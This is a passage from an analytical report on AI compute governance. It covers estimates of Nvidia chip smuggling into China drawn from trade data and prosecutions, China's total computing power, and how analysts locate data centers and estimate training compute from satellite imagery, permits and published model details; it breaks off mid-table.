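The gap could also have innocent explanations. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but these normally add only a few percent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Shipments that leave in December and arrive in January make little difference over two years. If the two countries record the same chips under different product codes, that could create a large gap, as the US and Taiwanese figures show, unless the comparison first adds up the neighboring codes.

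Routing could matter as much. Statisticians normally credit an import to the country where the goods were made, and an export to the last destination the exporter knows of. China would therefore record a server assembled in Malaysia and sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. The same convention counts slightly against the smuggling explanation, because China should record a server assembled in Taiwan and rerouted through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, unless the importer gave Malaysia as its origin.

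Further checks could help identify the cause of the gap. If Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were too small to account for it, routing would be a poor explanation. If there were a similar gap for laptops, which nobody needs to smuggle, bookkeeping would be more likely.

Epoch AI's figures for two large smuggling reports imply a price of $18,000 to $23,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would equal 140,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents if every server in it held restricted chips. That is unlikely, because China can import ordinary servers legally. But the gap also misses chips that travel by other routes or that smugglers mislabel at both ends, so smuggling could exceed it. Chinese sellers have told reporters about relabeling shipments as tea or toys.

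Records of individual shipments sometimes name the chip, which national totals never do. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched such records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the six months to January 2026, often as one item in a much larger contract.

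C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, so its totals certainly understate the trade. The records are more useful for identifying buyers, intermediaries and routes. Some of the shipments may be legitimate. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, which would be a lawful reason to send a chip there from Taiwan. Testing less readily explains why some high-value shipments then went on to Hong Kong with no freight cost, insurance or weight on the form.

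### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes, though headline figures rarely show how many chips reached China. In late 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hsu, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in what prosecutors called the first conviction for diverting AI chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) describes how the scheme disguised Nvidia H100s and H200s on shipping papers as adapters and ordinary computer servers. The $160 million includes all the chips the scheme aimed to send. Investigators seized some of them and stopped about $100 million more from leaving. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that arrived.

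The Supermicro case is far larger. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that servers then went to China in unmarked boxes. They put a value on the shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there.

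Prosecutors say the contractor and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to get through a US inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China, and the charges against the other two men remain allegations. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, is a fugitive. Supermicro is not a defendant (The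 Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Alibaba denies reports that name it as a recipient (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's inventory

Nobody has proved anything comparable about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. It is under suspicion because it imported more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia inventoried the sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports, without a known location.

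This discrepancy is far more useful than the Malaysian one because it concerns one company and one product. An investigator can ask Megaspeed for the address of each missing server. But the gap doesn't prove that anyone sent the chips to China. Some may have arrived after Nvidia's count, gone to sites it didn't visit, or sat in storage. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Admits Chip Smuggling Amid Senate Security Grilling* (2026), Huang testified that Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let its staff inspect servers that were still in their boxes. If the boxes did contain servers, they could innocently account for part of the gap.

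The inventory could also overstate the number of chips. If the allegations in the Supermicro case are right, smugglers can fill a warehouse with convincing shells, which an inspector who only counts boxes or reads stickers would include. For the inventory to be reliable, inspectors have to confirm that the chips are real and that each one is the chip listed on the invoice.

Megaspeed's growth was another warning sign. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings described in Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*. Growth that fast is a good reason to look at where the hardware went, though an honest company could also grow that fast in a boom.

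The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site, as Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports from a government statement. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has disclosed no charges. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, until November 2026, according to NPR's *Sen. Van Hollen on Nvidia scandal* (2026). Testifying to the Senate on December 3, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang conceded that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips but maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* quotes him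 attributing the problem to "our customer's customer's customer".

A rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips found in a Shanghai data center is more direct evidence that such hardware reaches China. Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, used serial numbers to trace it to a late 2025 delivery to a customer in Malaysia, which it has not named. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that financing documents connect the rack to a facility associated with a former Megaspeed executive. That connection does not show where Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are. Malaysia's trade minister responded by asking Nvidia to identify its Malaysian customers, so the government evidently did not know who they were.

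### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) combines cases like these to estimate how many AI chips smugglers moved into China in total through 2025. It estimates the number in two ways, from chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains and from chips for sale on the Chinese gray market.

The first approach starts with twelve cases, drawn from indictments and press reports, that total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro accounts for 141,000 of them and Megaspeed for 111,000. The other ten together make up about a tenth.

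Epoch AI then lowers this figure, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. At the middle of each range, Supermicro contributes about 106,000 H100-equivalents, Megaspeed 55,000 and the rest 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Epoch AI also takes off about 20 percent for inaccurate reporting, which leaves about 153,000.

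Nobody knows what share of all smuggling these cases represent, so Epoch AI has to assume a detection rate. If *K* is the computing power in known cases and *d* is the share of smuggling that comes to light, the total is *K* / *d*. With *K* at 153,000, the choice of *d* has these effects:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 610,000 |
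| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation for this approach gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone reproduces nearly the whole interval, so the other inputs matter much less. The 10 to 80 percent range for the detection rate comes from the main text, but a note gives 10 to 60 percent. With 60 percent as the upper limit, the lowest total in the table would be 255,000.

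The median detection rate of 25 percent comes from research on other crimes, mainly tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Epoch AI argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also reveals their earlier shipments. That seems right, but it only supports choosing a higher rate than for drugs, not 25 percent specifically.

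A single case can also change the estimate a lot. Without Supermicro, the same calculation at 25 percent gives about 270,000 instead of 610,000. But uncovering a scheme that large also raises the share of smuggling that investigators have detected, which should offset part of the increase. Counting only the $510 million of Supermicro servers for which prosecutors gave dates would lower the estimate to about 370,000.

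### The estimate from resellers

The second approach multiplies the number of gray-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors that claimed to sell restricted chips, but its reporters spoke to only 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that made the same claim and spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers were active that year and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips.

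With ranges this wide, the geometric mean is a better midpoint than the ordinary average. It gives about 75 sellers with 1,565 chips each, or 118,000 in total. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total for 2024 to around 144,000. It estimates 2025 the same way, but uses a wider range of seller numbers and allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when a US ban on Nvidia's H20 chip pushed Chinese buyers toward the gray market. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in those months.

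For both years combined, this approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI merges the two approaches by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the first. The merged estimate has a median of 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The lower end of the combined interval is higher than the lower end of either estimate. That would be reasonable if the two estimates had independent errors, because both would then be unlikely to be far too high at once. But they aren't fully independent, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the Financial Times' $1 billion of chips probably overlaps with the Supermicro servers to an extent that Epoch AI says it cannot determine. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the combined interval.

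Even as it stands, the interval allows very different conclusions about export controls. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the AI computing power located in China at the lower end, and well over half at the upper end.

### Other smuggling estimates

Two earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled smuggling through shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, and through real cloud companies that serve as fronts, buy in bulk and send on part of their stock. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran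 a similar simulation for 2025.

| H100-equivalents smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The first row has two versions of the CNAS estimate. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, while Epoch AI converts them using CNAS's assumption that about a third were the older, slower A100. The 2025 estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI believes around half the chips were the faster Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer.

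The three medians are within each other's error ranges, but the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's work, and Epoch AI took the basic structure and several inputs of its reseller estimate from CNAS. The most independent part of Epoch AI's analysis is its list of diversion cases.

CNAS researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may advertise the same chips, or chips they only hope to obtain.

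### How much computing power China has

Published figures for China's computing power differ partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's ownership dataset leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the smuggling estimate covers only chips that physically moved into China.

| What the figure covers | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | ChinaTalk |
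| Legal imports and domestic production | about 1.1 million | Implied by Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | Epoch AI |
| All chips in China | about 1.8 million | Sum of the two rows above |
| All chips that Chinese users can reach, including abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) | ChinaTalk |

The 1.1 million is based on Epoch AI's statement that the 282,000 H100-equivalents in known smuggling cases equal roughly a quarter of what China acquired legally or made itself. The total of 1.8 million is fairly close to the imports explorer's 10 percent share, which would be 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

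Rented computing power is probably the largest reason ChinaTalk's total is a million higher. Its figures for legal purchases and smuggling add up to about 910,000, which leaves 1.9 million for domestic chips and remote access. If domestic production was about 670,000, as Epoch AI's numbers imply, Chinese companies could use around 1.2 million H100-equivalents in other countries. That is more than either estimate of smuggling, and none of it would appear in customs records as a shipment to China. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. When Epoch AI wrote its report in April 2026, US rules generally allowed such rentals, subject to checks on the user and the purpose. New licensing rules for Southeast Asia followed in November.

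Analysts can also count the same chips as both smuggled and rented. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips may be running in China, which would make them smuggled, or in Malaysia for Chinese customers, which would make them rented. An estimate that takes smuggling from one source and rentals from another may include them twice.

China's own chip production is also uncertain. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that up to a million chips, nearly all Nvidia H200s, could go to China under a US rule that allowed such exports. It estimated that this would be four times what China could make itself that year. Epoch AI counts an H200 as equivalent to one H100, so IFP's estimate implies Chinese production of roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of Epoch AI's figure of 530,000 for Huawei alone in 2025, perhaps because the two organizations treat Huawei chips with TSMC silicon differently.

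ChinaTalk checked its estimate of 2.8 million against one by another analyst, who calculated how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. The analysts compared results only after both had finished, and the second estimate also came to about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk takes this as a sign that the work may be on the right track, but would be surprised if the number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

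The supply and demand estimates match this closely partly by luck. ChinaTalk's interval for the supply estimate runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million. If the demand estimate were equally uncertain and both methods were right on average, their results would differ by more than a third about half the time and fall within 5 percent of each other only about one time in ten. The match makes it less likely that either method is wrong by a factor of three or four, but it doesn't narrow the range enough to settle on 2.8 million.

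The two methods may measure different things, because idle chips add to supply without meeting any demand. The H100-equivalent also ignores memory, so it may undervalue H20 chips, which are mainly used to answer users' requests. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But its memory is fast, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's legal purchases would come to 1.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 460,000.

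ChinaTalk names smuggling and remote access as the main reasons for its wide range. Remote access should be much easier for a government to measure than smuggling, because a cloud company in Malaysia or Singapore has to bill its Chinese customers.

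## Finding large data centers from satellite images and permits

Customs records can show which country a chip entered, but not which building it went to. Large AI data centers are much easier to find than chips because each can draw as much electricity as a city and must release nearly all of it as heat. Even so, the first large public dataset of these sites relied mainly on what their owners chose to announce.

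### The first dataset and its gaps

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They ran automated web searches, added systems from public lists such as Top500, which depends on voluntary submissions, and looked up each system's chips, owner and location by hand. A system qualified if, when it started up, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system.

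Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, and coverage varied by company. It included 149,000 (43 percent) of Meta's reported 350,000 H100s, none of Apple's reported 180,000, and less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Nvidia and AMD publicize their customers' clusters to attract more buyers, while Google has little reason to describe chips it keeps for itself.

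The missing systems probably belonged mostly to companies, so the 80 percent is likely too low. If the dataset held 15 percent of the world's AI computing power and already included every government and university system, the public sector's true share would have been 3 percent rather than 20. The size of the increase is harder to judge because the 2019 figure may be too low for the same reason.

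Epoch AI has since retired the dataset. More searching would not have fixed the problem, because owners had no reason to announce most of their clusters and outsiders couldn't check the announcements they did make. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) presented a replacement that uses satellite images and permits to check capacity and construction progress independently. It began with 13 US sites, which held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By late November 2026, it covered 99 sites in several countries, with a combined IT power (the electrical power available to the computers) of 15.7 gigawatts.

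### How analysts find a site

The search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, its analysts looked through satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across one of Amazon's and one of Microsoft's.

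The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says images alone are probably not enough to discover unknown sites, because the buildings can look too generic. Epoch AI's experience mostly supports this, because its analysts already knew which county to search in Mississippi and were already searching the right business park in Ohio.

Once they have a location, analysts look for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse can be just as large, but it has trucks and loading areas around its edges. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels ten meters wide, can show when land was cleared and roofs were built. To count cooling fans, analysts need commercial images with pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and a recent one can cost from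 hundreds to several thousand dollars.

Permits give details that satellite images don't show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a US data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local governments put the permit documents online. These list the number of backup generators and the capacity of each. Some also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site, which makes the generators' total capacity a good guide to peak power. But Epoch AI finds that this guide is becoming less reliable for the largest AI sites, where backup capacity can be far below peak power.

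### From fans to chips

The electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system limits how much computing a building can do. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The next step is a simple formula:

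IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. The whole facility's peak power is the IT power multiplied by a second factor, normally 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimates that the towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gives their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, which is less than 1 percent above the model's estimate.

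To get from heat to chips, analysts need two more assumptions. The first is the cooling overhead. With an overhead of 1.1, chosen here for illustration, the Omaha building would have 191 megawatts of IT power. The second is the type of chip, which determines this calculation:

Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

At Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, Epoch AI's estimates imply about 1.67 kilowatts of IT power for each Google TPU v7 chip. If the Omaha building held only TPU v7s, it would have about 114,000 of them, equivalent to 267,000 H100s. The permit covers the building's cooling water, not its computers, so it doesn't confirm the chip model or count.

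Analysts occasionally know which chips a site has. When they don't, Epoch AI infers the chips from its estimates of which company owns which chips, assuming that a chip enters use about three months after it is sold. This reasoning could be circular, because some of the ownership estimates, including those for xAI, come from studying data centers. Epoch AI says it uses only the parts of the estimates that are independent of that research.

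### How large the errors are

The close match at Omaha is weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than it looks, because Epoch AI has learned the true cooling capacity in only two cases and has tuned the model with reference data. Where Epoch AI could compare the model with another estimate of a site's power, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that estimate. It expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for a site estimated at 100 megawatts means between 71 and 140 megawatts.

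Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts noticed the mistake because the estimate was so implausible, but they might well have missed it if the estimate had been only 50 percent too high.

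Comparing several kinds of evidence about a site helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power per building, based on sources such as company statements, cooling equipment and chip numbers. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The type of chip can affect an estimate of a data center's computing capacity more than the power does. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on November 6, 2026, the estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch AI had assumed that all the chips were Huawei's Ascend 910C, but now assumes a mix of four models, including 83,600 of Nvidia's slower H20. In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two of the researchers behind the first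 dataset, argued that satellite images reveal little about the number and type of chips inside a building. The Wuhu revision supports them on this point, though images have proved more useful for estimating power.

Dates are also uncertain. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach a gigawatt of total facility power in July 2026 and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio to do so in May. By its later estimates, Abilene reached a gigawatt only around November 1. Prometheus had 676 megawatts of IT power in late November, or about 810 megawatts for the whole facility at the usual ratio for hyperscalers, so it was at least six months late. These are only two sites, but a power planner should probably treat such forecasts as the earliest plausible dates.

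The largest uncertainty is how much computing power is at sites missing from the dataset. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Across that interval, the missing sites would have between about a quarter and more than twice as much computing power as the covered ones. The interval is this wide because the calculation divides the computing power at known sites by the world total from chip sales, and both figures are uncertain estimates.

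Coverage has also become harder to increase. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent in mid-September, with 86 sites. Over two months later, with 13 more sites, it was only two percentage points higher. The world's stock of chips grew in the meantime, but the slow progress also suggests that much of the uncovered stock is in smaller or harder-to-find sites.

### Checking what companies announce

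Satellite images can help check a company's claims about construction, even if they don't reveal how many chips a site holds. The Federation of American Scientists compared images with announcements by Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024, Khazna said that a 100-megawatt site in Ajman would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." By August, it had also moved the end of the first phase to December 2026, more than a year after the original date.

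Relying on permits alone can also lead analysts to underestimate how much power a data center can generate. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

The study is less useful as a test of Epoch AI's cooling model, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database and the estimate it cites for Colossus is very wide. That estimate runs from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, so it was very likely to include the published capacity of 300 megawatts.

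### Small sites, invisible cooling and unknown tenants

Epoch AI finds it harder to discover data centers below 100 megawatts, many of which occupy ordinary commercial or industrial buildings. These data centers are still large enough to matter for safety rules. At Meta's site in Aiken, which uses recent Nvidia chips, Epoch AI's figures imply about 1,140 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. A 50-megawatt site with the same equipment would have 57,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 percent of their rated speed, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 26 days.

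Some large buildings also have no cooling equipment that analysts can recognize from above. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

Even when a data center has been found, its user may be unknown, because developers and the companies they rent from often keep the terms for each site secret. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the owner of the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, but marked this as "speculative". On the same day, it cut its projection of the site's computing power from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, probably because a different owner would buy different chips. A wrong guess about the tenant can therefore also make the estimate of computing power wrong.

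Satellite images show almost nothing about a data center's workload or how many customers share its chips. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they have the same chip owner or operator, whether or not a network links them. A site with a million H100-equivalents therefore may not be a single cluster of that size.

Thermal images could show whether a data center is operating. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a thermal imaging satellite with a resolution of 3.5 meters. But training and inference both produce heat, so a government needs records or power measurements from inside the site to tell them apart.

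### Secrecy agreements with local governments

A developer often talks to local officials long before a satellite could photograph any construction. Many developers ask these officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from telling the public about the deal. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement, according to a study by Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby cited in the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*.

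In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, officials negotiated with the developer Applied Digital under nondisclosure agreements. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the secrecy left residents with unanswered questions and made them distrust their local leaders. In Minnesota, local governments signed similar contracts with companies including Meta and secretly approved data center projects, according to the Minnesota Reformer's *Bipartisan bill banning local officials from signing NDAs moving through Legislature*. The League of Minnesota Cities' *Lawmakers Consider Limits on Local Government Use of Nondisclosure Agreements* notes that some officials there said the agreements prevented them from commenting on the proposals at all.

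Local governments say they are competing with other places for the investment and want to negotiate in private. News From The States' *Want an AI data center in your city?* reports that companies say they have to protect proprietary information. Both are reasonable arguments for keeping a bid confidential while towns are competing for a project. They are weaker once a town has won the project, because rival towns can no longer use the information to outbid it.

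These agreements mainly delay outsiders who count data centers, since the agreements can't hide a construction site and the developer still needs permits. But power planners need information years in advance, when secrecy is most effective. The agreements can also hide who is behind a project, which analysts need to know to guess which chips the building will hold.

By August 21, 2026, members of more than a dozen state legislatures had introduced bills against such agreements, but only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure (Miller 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). A Minnesota bill had cleared a House committee in March. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned the agreements for data center projects at the agencies he oversees.

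In North Dakota, lawmakers considered an amendment that would still let agencies promise secrecy for information that state law already treats as confidential. The governor argued that without it, the state-owned Bank of North Dakota could sign a confidentiality agreement with a farm seeking a loan but not with an ethanol plant, according to News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*. If state law protects trade secrets, an exception like this could also cover the number and type of chips. Even a complete ban on confidentiality agreements would only let officials share what they know, and a county can approve a building without asking how many chips it will hold.

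### Huawei's data center in Horinger

In China, analysts have fewer public permits to work with. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is a good example of how much they can work out without them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated in November 2026 that the site had 170 megawatts of IT power and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. It built up the estimate one building at a time:

| Building | Main evidence | Start of operation | IT power added |
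|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished structure, turning fans | June 2025 | 42 MW |
| 4 | Finished structure, turning fans, parked cars | May 2026 | 45 MW |
| 5 | Finished structure, turning fans | August 2026 | 83 MW |
| 2 | Local government notice of completion | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 MW |

Satellite cameras can record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Water vapor can also be a sign that a building is operating. In March 2026 there appeared to be vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing, so Epoch AI did not yet count Building 4 as fully operational. For Building 2, it added three months to the date of the local government's notice to allow for installing the servers.

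The four buildings have an estimated combined capacity of 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI compared this estimate with the capacity of the substation (304 megawatts, 6 percent higher) and of the backup generators (230 megawatts, 20 percent lower). Both are close enough to the estimate that it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two.

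The next assumption has less support. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding development zone. This gives about 217 megawatts, the total in the table. But the zone's average may not apply to Huawei's newest AI buildings. If the three buildings now running were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

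Epoch AI also infers the types of chips at Horinger, about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, from estimates of Huawei's sales. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, gets about 2.5 times as much computing power from each megawatt as Horinger does. If Horinger used the same chips, its 170 megawatts would support around 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now believes that Huawei's Wuhu site contains Nvidia H20s, even though Nvidia is a competitor. Smuggled chips would be just as hard to identify in satellite images.

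Epoch AI puts Horinger's computing power at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. That figure appears to include Building 2, which was not yet running. The three operational buildings come to about 5.5 percent.

China has at least one AI data center larger than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that this site, also in Inner Mongolia, has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The owner is too uncertain for a decision on an export license, but this matters less for a rough estimate of China's total computing power, if the assumption about the chips is right.

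Publishing such findings may make later ones harder to obtain. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the older dataset hid the names of Chinese systems and rounded their figures, after reports that attention from US think tanks had made Chinese sources less open. The newer dataset names the sites. Chinese officials could respond by withholding notices like the one for Building 2, and analysts would then have to wait for a satellite image that shows fans turning.

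## Estimating the size of training runs from what developers publish

A satellite image may show that a data center is running, but not how large a training run is taking place there. To estimate that, analysts depend mostly on what developers publish about their models. The arithmetic is easy with the right details, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains two ways to do it.

### Counting from the model

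When a developer publishes the size of a language model and of its training data, analysts use this formula:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the words and pieces of words it processes during training, counting repeats. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

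Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should include only the parameters in use. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, an analyst who knows only the larger number will overestimate the training compute tenfold.

The formula can also overestimate because some parameters need no arithmetic. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, described a model with 213 million parameters that processed 7.5 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, but Epoch AI counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from 62 million parameters in tables that the model uses to look up words. Such tables are a tiny part of today's largest models. The formula underestimates for very long texts because it leaves out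 some of the work of comparing tokens with each other.

### Counting from the hardware

If the developer describes its hardware instead, the calculation is:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training the model. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Developers rarely report utilization, so Epoch AI prefers to count the operations in the model when it can.

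Peak speed depends on the number format. A chip can perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days:

| Utilization | 16-bit format | 8-bit format |
|---|---|---|
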